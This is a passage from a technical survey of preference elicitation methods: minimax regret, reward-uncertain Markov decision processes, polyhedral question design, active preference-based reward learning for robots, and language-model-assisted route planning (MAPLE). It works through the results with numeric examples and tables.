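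The rule's choice can also depend on a plan it would never recommend. Suppose the planner hadn't found p1. The fastest plan would then be p2, with a time of 6, so the worst regret of p7 would drop from 8 to 6 while that of p5 stayed at 7, and the rule would pick p7. Under the other two rules, removing a plan can't reverse the ranking of two others.

Like the other rules, minimising worst-case regret depends on the features' units, even though it needs no prior. It treats 7 units of cost and 7 units of time as equally bad. If both features are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, p3 has the lowest worst-case regret, worst-case score and expected score, so all three rules choose it.

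The main argument for minimax regret is its guarantee. If w is in W and the value function is right, a user who gets p5 can't lose more than 7, however common or rare her preferences are. The expected score of p7 means little if the prior is wrong. For a single important decision with no data on similar people, a limit on the loss may be worth more than a high expected score.

The argument for a distribution is that extreme users are sometimes known to be rare. In the population from the previous example, 98 per cent of patients have a w between 0 and 0.6. Giving everyone p5 instead of p7 would worsen this group's scores by 4.3 on average. It would improve the other 2 per cent's scores by only about 1.6, and the patient with w = 0.95 would still score 10.1, compared with 5.05 under p1.

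Asking her one question helps much more than changing the rule. If the planner asks "p7 or p1?" and then recommends the plan she picks, the worst regret falls from 7 to 0.71 after either answer. Showing her both plans and letting her choose has the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues object that methods for uncertain rewards assume the user's true preferences become known only while the policy is being executed, whereas their user chooses a plan before execution begins. That description fits the minimax regret rule by itself, but it is less accurate for methods that use the rule to decide what to ask.

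### Markov decision processes with unknown rewards

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier developed such a method for problems in which actions have uncertain results. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after an action, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The solution is a policy, which gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

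Each policy has an occupancy frequency f(s, a), the total discounted probability of being in state s and taking action a. The policy's value is

V(f, r) = Σ f(s, a) r(s, a)

This is a linear value function, with the frequencies as features and the rewards as weights. In the prenatal testing model, the features were probabilities and the weights were utilities.

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Regan and Boutilier start from the observation that people find it difficult and slow to specify rewards precisely. Their aim is to get a good policy with as little precision as possible. The program knows only that the reward function lies in a set R, which starts with rough bounds from an expert and shrinks as the user answers questions. Each bound or answer is a linear inequality, so R is a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The rule becomes

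MMR(R) = min_f max_r max_g [V(g, r) − V(f, r)], with r in R

where f and g range over all policies.

Regan and Boutilier describe this as a game in which the planner chooses f, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the reward function r and its best policy g to maximise the planner's loss. They prefer minimax regret to maximin because maximin policies are very conservative and don't show how much the result could improve with more information. A low worst-case value may mean that nothing better is possible under the worst-case rewards, whereas a large worst-case regret always comes with a specific reward function and a policy that would do better under it, so the program has something to ask the user about.

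### Computing the policy

R usually contains infinitely many reward functions, so the program can't check them one by one. Regan and Boutilier build up the relevant ones gradually:

1. Start with a few reward functions and the best policy for each.
2. Find the policy f with the smallest worst regret over these reward functions.
3. Search all of R for the reward function that gives f the largest regret.
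4. If this regret is larger than the one in step 2, add the reward function and its best policy to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise f is the minimax regret policy.

Step 2 is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Step 3 was the bottleneck in the 2009 method. Xu and Mannor showed in the same year that the whole problem is NP-hard, so every known exact method can take exponential time.

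Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, speed up step 3 by using the fact that the adversary's policy must be the best one for some reward function in R. They call such policies nondominated. On the seven plans, these would be p7, p3 and p1, which form the lower convex hull. Given a list of the nondominated policies, the program can solve one small linear program for each to find the reward function under which that policy beats f by the most. On very small MDPs with three to seven states, this took about a tenth as long as the 2009 method.

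The program still has to find the nondominated policies. The πWitness algorithm takes a policy already on its list, changes the action in one state, and looks for a reward function under which the changed policy has a higher value than every policy on the list. If one exists, it adds the best policy for that reward function. The list is complete when no such change to any listed policy yields such a reward function.

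The length of the list depends mainly on how many numbers in the reward function are unknown. These are the averages for MDPs with 64 states:

| Unknown numbers | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states matters much less. When the reward depended on only two of the variables that describe a state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies from about 3 to about 11. Splitting one feature into several can therefore make this method much slower, and it also changes what a uniform prior means.

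A small part of the list is often enough. Suppose that, for every reward function in R, the best policy on a partial list is within ε of the true best. Regan and Boutilier prove that the worst regret the program calculates is then too low by at most ε, and that the true worst regret of the policy it chooses is at most 2ε above the minimum. In tests with 256 states and six unknown numbers, 500 policies brought the error in the calculated regret below 2 per cent. Finding them took just under two hours on average, but the program can do this before it interacts with the user. Each later calculation took less than half a second.

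### How quickly regret falls

The simplest question in this method is whether a reward r(s, a) is at least some number b. To choose the reward, the program finds the gap between the highest and lowest values that R allows for each r(s, a), then multiplies it by how often the current minimax regret policy takes that action in that state. It asks about the reward with the largest product and sets b at the middle of the gap. This favours rewards that are uncertain and that matter to the current policy. It takes much less computation than calculating the value of information, but it doesn't check whether either answer would change the policy.

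Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, tested these questions on a model of a system called COACH, which guides people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. At each moment it can wait, give one of five increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. A stronger prompt is more likely to work, but it takes away some of the person's independence. The task has 14 steps, and the reward adds up four parts:

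r = r_goal + r_progress + r_delay + r_prompt

The first two are rewards for finishing the task and for completing a step, and the other two are penalties for delay and for prompting. A caregiver would have to supply the values, and there are 12 unknown numbers in total.

Regan and Boutilier compared two versions of the program. Both began with less than 5 per cent of the nondominated policies, so that each calculation took no more than a second. One kept the same policies throughout. The other spent ten seconds of waiting time after each question removing policies that the answers had ruled out and adding better ones.

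| | Fixed list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions until the regret bound fell to 20% of its initial value | almost 35 | about 12 |
| Final result | stuck at about 18% after roughly 40 questions | optimal policy after about 60 questions |

Sixty questions is five per unknown number. A program that stops once regret is tolerable needs far fewer, which supports the original idea that a good policy doesn't require precise rewards.

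These percentages refer to an upper bound on the regret, which includes the possible error from the incomplete list, so part of the fall comes from better computation, not from the user's answers. The experiment does not show whether a program with a prior would have needed fewer questions, because both versions used minimax regret.

No caregivers took part. The program's questions were about a simulated reward function, and a real caregiver may find it hard to say whether the penalty for a strong prompt is at least some number. Regan and Boutilier suggest asking people to compare two sequences of events instead, perhaps summarised as counts of the events that affect the reward. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, also from 2011, they develop ways of choosing questions for rewards that add up separate parts, as in COACH, and test them on assistive technology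 and on autonomic computing, in which computer systems manage their own resources. In autonomic computing, finding a reward may require a demanding calculation of how useful extra resources would be, so answering a question can take computing time rather than test a person's patience.

Other researchers have changed when the program asks and what it asks about. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini (2013) have the program ask questions while it searches for a policy, and only when it can't continue without an answer. They prove that the number of questions it asks before finding an optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

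Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to uncertainty about side effects. Their program has no information about which parts of its surroundings the user would mind it changing, so it changes only those the user has explicitly permitted. It picks questions about the other parts to minimise its maximum regret. For example, if the route around a vase is just as short, asking whether the program may move the vase would do little to reduce that regret.

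### Cutting down the set of weights

Questions can also aim to shrink the set of possible weights, regardless of the decision. Market researchers do this with the polyhedral method, which Toubia and colleagues introduced in the early 2000s. A customer chooses between two products, the answer cuts the polyhedron of possible weights into two parts of roughly equal size, and the program discards one of them. The method works well in practice, but successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which leaves the polyhedron thin in one direction and long in another. There was no proof that it would always shrink to a point.

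Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, provide such a proof for a modified method. Their program finds the smallest ball that contains the polyhedron and makes a series of cuts through its centre, each at right angles to the others. It decides where to cut first and then constructs two products whose comparison gives exactly that cut. With n weights that add up to one, each round takes n − 1 questions and multiplies the radius of the ball by at most

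√(1 − 1/(n − 1))

This formula applies to three or more features. With three, 14 questions are enough to guarantee that the error bound falls to a tenth of its initial value. With six, the guarantee takes 105 questions. With two features, the program can halve the interval with each question, so four questions are enough.

Most users wouldn't answer 105 questions, but that number is the worst case. In Wei and colleagues' numerical experiments with linear functions, the new method converged about as fast as the original. They acknowledge that a full round of cuts may reduce the polyhedron less per question on average.

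The options in a question don't need to exist, so a planner could ask a user to compare two imaginary trips before it starts to search. But in the seven-plan example, once a user has picked p7 over p1, further questions could improve her score by at most 0.71.

Wei and colleagues extend their method to curved utility functions of a single quantity, such as money. They approximate the curve with straight segments and treat the rise over each segment as an unknown weight, so the set of possible curves is again a polyhedron. The questions now compare lotteries whose prizes all lie at the ends of segments. The approximation can match the true curve exactly at those points, so a correct answer can't rule out the true curve. The program adds segments as it goes.

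They also apply the linear method to pricing wireless headsets. The seller chooses a cautious price for each customer based on the set of weights that remains after the questions, and a smaller set allows a less cautious price.

All these guarantees depend on the user answering correctly. Suppose the program asks a user who cares only about time "p7 or p1?" and she clicks p7 by mistake. The program then limits w to at most 5/7 and recommends p7 with a guaranteed regret of no more than 0.71, but her actual regret is 8. Set-based methods can allow for errors, as the Bradley–Terry model does for methods with a prior. Wei and colleagues describe a method by Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) that lets the program treat a limited number of past answers as reversed.

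*A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a University of Waterloo thesis, points out that standard elicitation methods assume people maximise expected utility, although psychologists have strong evidence that people systematically depart from this in risky choices. The thesis shows that these methods can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, which describes such choices better. This matters most for questions about lotteries, including standard gambles. Allowing for a few reversed answers wouldn't solve the problem, because a careful user could depart from expected utility in the same direction every time.

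## Learning a robot's weights from comparisons

Regan and Boutilier suggested that a caregiver who can't put a number on the penalty for a strong prompt might still be able to compare two sequences of events. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people also struggle to give a robot's motion a numerical score, and to demonstrate some motions, such as those of an arm with many joints. Their program therefore has a person choose the better of two trajectories. In a driving simulation, it learned the person's weights faster than versions that didn't choose which pairs to show or didn't construct new trajectories for the pairs.

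Researchers call this approach active preference-based reward learning. "Active" means the program chooses the questions, and "reward" is the usual robotics term for a value function in which higher is better.

### Features, weights and samples

A trajectory ξ is the sequence of states that a robot passes through. Each state s has features φ(s), such as the gripper's distance from a person, and the program adds them up along the trajectory to get φ(ξ). The value function is

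R(ξ, w) = w · φ(ξ) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(ξ), where higher is better

Some weights can be negative here, because a user may want the robot far from a laptop but close to the table. The program therefore requires the squares of the weights to sum to at most one, since it can't scale the weights themselves to sum to one. This confines w to the unit ball. The direction of w determines the ranking of trajectories, and its length, as before, measures the user's consistency.

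A uniform prior over the ball treats both directions of every feature as equally likely, so it assigns probability 1/2 to the user wanting the robot to tilt a full coffee cup. If the right direction is obvious for four features, only 1/16 of the ball has all four signs right. Even with error-free answers, the robot needs at least four comparisons to learn these signs, which anyone could have told it at the start.

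The prior also depends on the features' units, as it does for travel time and cost. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) rescale the features so that they all vary by the same amount when the robot moves at random. It then doesn't matter whether distances are measured in centimetres or metres, but the scale depends on how much each feature varies under random motion in that particular scene.

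After a few noisy answers the posterior has no simple formula, so the program represents it by a sample of weight vectors. A common way to draw the sample is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a small random step from the current vector. If the new vector has a higher posterior density, the program moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new density divided by the current one. Over many steps, it visits each part of the ball about in proportion to that part's posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio of two densities, so the program doesn't have to calculate the integral in Bayes' rule.

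Sampling becomes harder when the reward function is a model with many parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that first trains such a model on a small set of comparisons and finds the few main directions in which the parameters moved during training. It then keeps a Gaussian distribution over positions along those directions and updates it after each answer. This leaves only a few numbers to track, but later answers can't move the parameters in directions that weren't found from the first comparisons.

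### Choosing the next pair

One round of learning has four steps:

1. Draw M weight vectors from the current distribution.
2. For each candidate pair of trajectories, calculate how much information the answer is expected to carry about w.
3. Show the user the pair with the highest value and record the choice.
4. Update the distribution with Bayes' rule and return to step 1.

The information gain in step 2 is the expected reduction in the entropy of w. For a pair Q, where q is the trajectory that the user picks, Bıyık and colleagues estimate it from the sample as

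I(Q) = (1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | Q, w) log₂ [ M P(q | Q, w) / Σ_w′ P(q | Q, w′) ]

The same quantity equals the robot's uncertainty about which trajectory the user will pick, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the user's weights. The remaining uncertainty is large when the user finds the two trajectories almost equally good. A question therefore scores well if different users would answer it differently and each of them would find it easy to answer.

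Sadigh and colleagues used a different measure, volume removal, which is the amount of probability that the answer to a question is expected to remove from the weight vectors. For a question comparing trajectories A and B, the score is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the user picks A, averaged over the sampled weight vectors. The table compares the two measures for a sample of four weight vectors.

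| Question | Probability of picking A, for each vector | Volume removal | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are identical | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Users disagree about A and B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Nearly everyone prefers A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first two questions the same score because it uses only the average probability. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories always gets the highest possible volume-removal score, although the answer carries no information. They argue that the method had worked in practice because programs rarely found this optimum and instead returned lower-scoring questions that happened to be informative.

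Even when the trajectories differ, volume removal can produce questions that nobody can answer. Suppose a robot has a uniform prior over the user's preferred speed, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 divides this range best. This would be an excellent question for an error-free user, but a real user can't see the difference.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both measures in four simulated tasks with 100 artificial users, and information gain learned the weights faster in all four. In their user studies, 15 people answered questions about two simulations and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulations they significantly preferred the behaviour learned from them.

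The program can also offer an "about equal" button. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a number δ, the smallest difference in reward that the user notices. With δ = 1, the value they chose, a user who values two trajectories identically would press the button about 46 per cent of the time. In their simulations, the button reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning.

They also subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its cost. They prove that this rule is optimal for the total they are maximising, because other answers can, on average, only reduce how much information a question adds. In Boutilier's example of six outcomes in a circle, no single question changes the recommendation, but this program would still ask a first question because it carries about 0.92 bits. The rule requires somebody to express the user's time in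 bits.

### When demonstrations mislead

People often teach a robot by demonstrating a task a few times, and the robot can start with a distribution over the weights based on those demonstrations instead of a uniform prior. This works badly if the teacher neglected something important. For example, someone who guides an arm carrying coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let its distance from a laptop vary.

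Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this with a separate consistency parameter βᵢ for each feature:

P(ξ | w, β) is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(ξ))

Only the product βᵢwᵢ enters the formula. A teacher who cares about the laptop but pays it no attention (βᵢ = 0) therefore produces the same demonstrations as a teacher who doesn't care about it (wᵢ = 0). Standard methods use a single β for all features, so they model the variation in the demonstrations as indifference and estimate a weight near zero for the laptop.

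Their program looks for such gaps in the demonstrations. It measures how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next and compares this with the variation from simulated teachers who did or did not attend to that feature. High variation suggests that the user either overlooked the feature or doesn't care about it, and the program has to ask the user which. A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task, so that the program doesn't ask about them.

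At first, Merker and colleagues had the robot name the neglected feature and request more demonstrations. In a test with twelve people and a real robot arm, the learned reward function improved slightly when the robot named the feature and got slightly worse when it didn't. Much of the difference came from the program giving the named feature more weight in the new demonstrations. When the program made the same adjustment for every group of demonstrations, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

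### Keeping part of a belief and discarding the rest

In a later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the weights that the demonstrations suggest, then edit the distribution before asking any questions. In the table, precision is the inverse of the variance, so higher precision means a more confident belief.

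| Type of feature | Mean of its weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As in the demonstrations | As in the demonstrations |
| Badly taught | 0 | 0, so the density is flat |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Up to the median for well-taught features |

To identify irrelevant features, the program queries a language model ten times about whether each feature matters. The more often the answer is no, the more tightly the prior concentrates that feature's weight near zero. The program then chooses comparisons by information gain as usual. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the badly taught features, so the most informative pairs tend to differ on those.

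A small example shows why flattening the belief can help. Suppose a user's true weight on distance from people is 0.6, but the demonstrations lead the robot to a Gaussian belief with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.1. The density at 0.6 is then about 3.7 million times lower than at 0.05. Suppose also that each comparison shows two trajectories that differ only on this feature, by 5 units. A user with weight 0.6 would pick the more distant trajectory with probability 0.95, and a user with weight 0.05 would do so with probability 0.56. Each time the user picks the more distant trajectory, the odds of 0.6 against 0.05 rise by a factor of about 1.7, so 0.6 would become as probable as 0.05 only after 29 such answers in a row. With a flat prior, the two values start equally probable, and 0.6 is 14 times as probable after five such answers.

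Merker and colleagues tested the edited prior in two simulated scenes. In one, an arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. In the other, it carries coffee past a laptop and a person. Each scene has four features that matter and four distractors, such as the distance to a banana. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the features that matter. Each scene has four ways to ignore one feature and six ways to ignore two, for a total of 20 configurations.

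The standard method started from a uniform prior over the unit ball and updated it with the demonstrations, taking them at face value. Merker and colleagues scored each method by the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that its learned weights ranked highest. Over all 20 configurations, the edited prior beat the standard method by 13.0 per cent after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions, when the teacher had ignored both the distance from the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

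Other variants help locate the source of the gain. Replacing the posterior with a Gaussian made the standard method worse, so the improvement doesn't come from that approximation. A version that only pushed the irrelevant weights towards zero beat the standard method but not the full edited prior. Merker and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from removing the misleading evidence about the badly taught features. The edited prior also beat a method that kept the original belief and aimed its questions at those features, so asking about the right feature isn't enough if the program starts with strong confidence in the wrong answer.

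The simulation favours discarding evidence because its teacher ignored the chosen features completely. The demonstrations therefore contained nothing useful about those features, and the program lost nothing by flattening its belief about them. A real teacher may attend to a feature some of the time, in which case a flat prior discards some useful information.

The program also loses information when it wrongly flags a feature that the demonstrations had shown to matter, because it resets the mean of that feature's weight to zero. In some configurations, such as one involving the cup's height above the table, the edited prior did worse than a version with the correct diagnosis until enough comparisons had replaced the lost information.

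### Telling the user what to look at

The second part of the method is an explanation given before the comparisons. The robot names the badly taught feature, such as distance from the person, and asks the user to focus on it. The program then sets β to zero for all the other features because it assumes that the user ignores them.

In simulation, when the teacher had neglected one feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. In both scenes, adding explanations to the standard method made it perform worse in the long run, even when the explanations were perfectly correct.

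Merker and colleagues trace the decline to restricting the weights to the unit ball, which means their squares can add up to at most one. Suppose the true weights on distance from the person and distance from the laptop are both 0.6. If the user consistently prefers trajectories that stay away from the person, the estimated weight on that feature may grow to 0.9, which limits the laptop's weight to about 0.44. The robot would then treat the person as at least twice as important as the laptop, although no answer had compared the two.

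A comparison on a single feature mostly shows which direction the user prefers, not how much of another feature they would give up. For example, a choice between a $300 flight and a $500 flight of the same length doesn't show how much the user would pay to save an hour. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the user's attention once the neglected feature is better understood, but they have not tested when to do this.

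In a user study, 12 people compared simulated trajectories of an arm carrying coffee. A 2×2 design varied whether the prior was standard or edited and whether the comparisons included an explanation. Each participant completed all four combinations, with ten comparisons for each of two tasks. Editing the prior and adding explanations each improved the learned reward function (F(1,11) = 126.68 and 71.92, respectively; p < 0.001 for both). Each change alone helped about equally, and together they helped more than expected from their separate effects.

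Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the participants' rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, a problem that also appeared in the simulations.

The decline after many questions did not stop explanations from helping here, but participants answered only ten questions per task. Several other conditions also made the study easier than real use:

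- The program received the correct list of well-taught, badly taught and irrelevant features, so the study did not test the diagnosis.
- The researchers told participants the four objectives and showed them examples of good trajectories. They then scored the result against their own reward function, so a participant who sincerely preferred a different balance would have lowered the score.
- A simulated teacher produced the demonstrations, and every participant began from the same flawed belief for each task. The large F values show that the effect was consistent across these 12 people, but not that it would be the same for other flawed demonstrations.

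Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of people who made comparisons with that of people who had physically guided the arm in the team's earlier study. Physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant with 12 people in each group.

The final experiment ran the learned behaviour on a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrator had ignored the cat, the robot still carried the knife much closer to it after ten comparisons with the standard method than with the edited prior. Few trajectories in the program's collection stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, which made it harder to find comparisons that would teach the robot to balance the two. When the demonstrator had ignored the direction of the blade, all the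 methods did about equally well, because the trajectories varied widely in direction and useful comparisons were plentiful.

### Designing the scene as well as the question

A program that can only choose from existing trajectories may have no informative pair to show. If every route on a map runs over asphalt, comparing routes cannot reveal how the user feels about grass. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) let the program construct both the trajectories and the surroundings.

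To construct trajectories, the program draws many weight vectors from its current distribution and keeps a few that point in very different directions. For each one, it computes the trajectory that would be best if those were the user's true weights. It then shows the user the pair with the highest information gain. Tung and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning. Each trajectory is the best choice for some possible user, so the user compares two sensible options, much like choosing between plans on the lower convex hull.

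An outer search changes the surroundings, for example by replacing grass with gravel on part of a map. The program tries one version, finds the most informative pair of trajectories in it, and uses the result to predict which version to try next. After a set number of attempts, it shows the user the best pair it has found.

The 2025 tests used ten simulated users and two navigation tasks, one on a grid of different terrains and one on street maps. The full method, CRED, converged within 15 questions. The best alternative, which picked the most informative pair from randomly generated trajectories, took about 25 in the cases where it converged. Tung and colleagues then measured how far the robot's reward in new surroundings fell short of the best possible.

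| Method | Shortfall on the grid | Shortfall on street maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Counterfactual trajectories only | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| Designed surroundings only | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Both (CRED) | 0.70% | 0.01% |

CRED reduced the shortfall by 84 per cent on the grid and by 97 per cent on the street maps. The street-map result matters less because the alternative was already within a third of a per cent of the optimum, and only the grid results were statistically significant against every alternative. Neither half of the method did better alone than random trajectories. A new map seems to help only if the program also finds the routes that users with different preferences would choose on it, and those routes may hardly differ if the map stays the same.

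*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version on people, with a uniform prior over the weights. The 25 participants answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The researchers told them what to prefer, such as keeping the robot's cup away from electronics, so that there was a correct answer to measure against. The table gives the median correlation between the true and learned rewards.

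| Method | Tabletop task | Navigation task |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Trajectories close to the current best estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's differences from the other methods were all statistically significant, except its difference from random trajectories in the tabletop task. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier. In simulated navigation, random trajectories in random surroundings had been competitive with CRED, partly because they did not have to reach the goal and so covered a wider range of features. People found those trajectories harder to interpret, which was not a problem for the simulated users.

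CRED needs a lot of computation because each version of the surroundings requires a new search for trajectories. It also assumes that a user's weights are the same in an imagined scene as in a real one. Someone may let a delivery robot cross the grass on an invented map but object when the grass is their own lawn. If the features don't record whose grass it is, the program will apply the answer from the invented map to the lawn.

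## Route planning with a language model's help

Someone who doesn't want a delivery robot on her lawn can say so in one sentence, which is easier than comparing pairs of routes until the planner can infer it. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) uses a large language model to turn the user's sentences into a distribution over weights, then refines that distribution using her comparisons.

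### From a sentence to a distribution

Their main test is a route planner that uses OpenStreetMap data. It scores each route on ten features: time, speed, safety, scenery, nearby petrol stations, nearby charging stations, suitability for human drivers, suitability for autopilot, how easy the route is on the battery, and how well it lets the battery recharge on the way. Each feature is a short phrase, and a separate model C calculates how well a route τ fits the phrase cᵢ. The value function is

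V(τ, w) = Σ wᵢ C(τ, cᵢ), where higher is better

To interpret a sentence, the program gives the language model the list of features, the sentence and some examples of instructions with matching weights. The language model returns a weight for every feature. The program repeats the request with some randomness to collect several weight vectors, and gives any other vector w a density proportional to

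exp(−β_L × average distance from w to the language model's answers)

Suppose there are only two features, the answers for w are 0.6 and 0.8, and β_L is 10. The density is then flat between 0.6 and 0.8 and halves with every 0.07 outside that range. A hundred more answers of the same kind wouldn't narrow it, because the formula averages the distances. The influence of the language model's answers therefore depends heavily on β_L, which the designer chooses.

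Mahmud and colleagues also tried asking the language model for a lowest and highest value for each weight, then using a uniform distribution over those ranges. This did worse in both of their tests, so their published results use the first method.

The user's comparisons enter through the Bradley–Terry model:

P(w | sentences, choices) ∝ P(choices | w) × P(w | sentences)

If she explains a choice, for example by saying that route A looks safer, the program adds the explanation to her earlier sentences and updates the second factor as well.

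### Finding questions that users can answer

The program scores each possible comparison by its variation ratio. In Mahmud and colleagues' printed formula, this is the probability that a user with weights w would pick the route she likes less, averaged over the sampled weights. This score favours questions that are difficult to answer, a problem that information gain doesn't have. In the earlier robot example with four weight vectors, the pair of identical trajectories would score 0.5, while the pair that divided the users would score only 0.1, the same as the pair on which nearly everyone agreed.

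Mahmud and colleagues try to filter out questions that are too hard for the user. The user can report that a question was too hard, perhaps because the two routes were equally safe. The language model uses these comments to check the ten highest-scoring questions in turn, and the user gets the first one it classifies as answerable. If it rejects all ten, the user gets the highest-scoring one.

The filter helps only if the language model approves answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. On the routing task, Gemini 1.5 Pro approved 72 per cent of the answerable questions and 38 per cent of the unanswerable ones. The much smaller Mistral-7B approved 65 and 70 per cent respectively, so using it would have been worse than having no filter.

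About 64 per cent of all routing questions were answerable. Without the filter, only 43 per cent of the questions the program asked were answerable, which fits the variation ratio's tendency to select hard questions. With Gemini as the filter, that share rose to 58 per cent, or about 17 answers from 30 questions instead of 13. In the household test, only about a fifth of the questions got an answer, and the filter added one to three answers over 30 questions.

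### Results with simulated users

Mahmud and colleagues simulated all the users. For the routing test, they prepared 50 clear instructions and 50 in more natural language, each based on a known set of weights. A clear instruction might be a request for a safe, scenic route with little concern for time, while the natural version might describe a weekend drive in the countryside with the family. The household test used a simulated robot moving around a small grid, with five features covering behavior such as avoiding walls and not putting objects on the stove.

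The baseline, B-REX, learns from comparisons alone. Both methods received randomly chosen comparisons, to isolate the effect of language. The table shows the results for natural instructions after five rounds of feedback. Accuracy is the share of new comparisons that the learned weights predict correctly. Extra cost is how much worse the resulting plan is than the best plan for the user's true weights.

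| Method | Routing accuracy | Routing extra cost | Household accuracy | Household extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-REX | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| MAPLE with Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 3.90 |
| MAPLE with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| MAPLE with Mistral Large 2 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

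Using language cut the extra cost in routing by roughly half or more. B-REX came closer to MAPLE's accuracy as the number of comparisons approached 30. In the household test, GPT-4o-mini was about as accurate as B-REX, but its plans had nearly three times the extra cost because it gave badly wrong weights for certain instructions. Accuracy on pairs may not reveal such errors, because a planner searches for the plan that scores highest under the learned weights, which may be unlike any plan in the comparisons.

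With MAPLE, the direction of the learned weights hardly changed as the comparisons came in. That direction alone determines how routes rank, so the ranking seems to have come mostly from the sentence rather than the comparisons. This is partly because each sentence in the test described a known set of weights, which a good enough translation would nearly recover. A real driver who asks for a scenic route may never have considered how many minutes the scenery is worth. Mahmud and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

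### Four ways to read a sentence

Suppose a driver tells the planner, "I would rather arrive late than drive on motorways." None of MAPLE's ten features records motorways, and Mahmud and colleagues treat instructions that the features can't capture as beyond their scope, though they suggest that a language model could propose new features. If the planner does measure motorway distance, it can use

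V(p, r) = minutes(p) + r × motorway kilometres(p), where lower is better

The weight r is the number of extra minutes the driver would accept to avoid a kilometre of motorway. She has three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Motorway km | V(p, r) | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 60 | 50 | 60 + 50r | r is below 1/3 |
| Mixed | 75 | 5 | 75 + 5r | r is between 1/3 and 13 |
| Back roads | 140 | 0 | 140 | r is above 13 |

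If the planner treats the sentence as a hard constraint, it removes every route with any motorway and returns the back roads. The driver's words support this, since she set no limit on how late she would arrive. But she would spend 65 minutes avoiding five kilometres of motorway. And if every route crossed a motorway bridge, the planner would find no route at all.

If the sentence is instead used to set a prior, as in MAPLE, the language model might centre the prior for r on 2 minutes per kilometre. The mixed route then has an expected score of 85, compared with 140 for the back roads and 160 for the motorway, so the same sentence leads to a different plan.

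A planner can also treat the sentence as an answer with a likelihood, P(sentence | r), and combine it with a separate prior. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers have an r of 0.1, 25 per cent an r of 1, and 5 per cent an r of 20. Their probabilities of saying this sentence are 0.02, 0.4 and 0.3, because drivers in the last group usually say something blunter, such as "no motorways". Given the sentence, the planner assigns the middle group a probability of about 78 per cent and again picks the mixed route. Merker and colleagues note that their robot method could also use natural language instead of demonstrations to supply the likelihood.

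A likelihood lets the planner keep a prior from earlier users, but someone has to estimate how people with different weights talk. MAPLE's language model maps the sentence directly to weights, so its answer may already reflect what drivers usually want. If so, multiplying that answer by a population prior would count those preferences twice.

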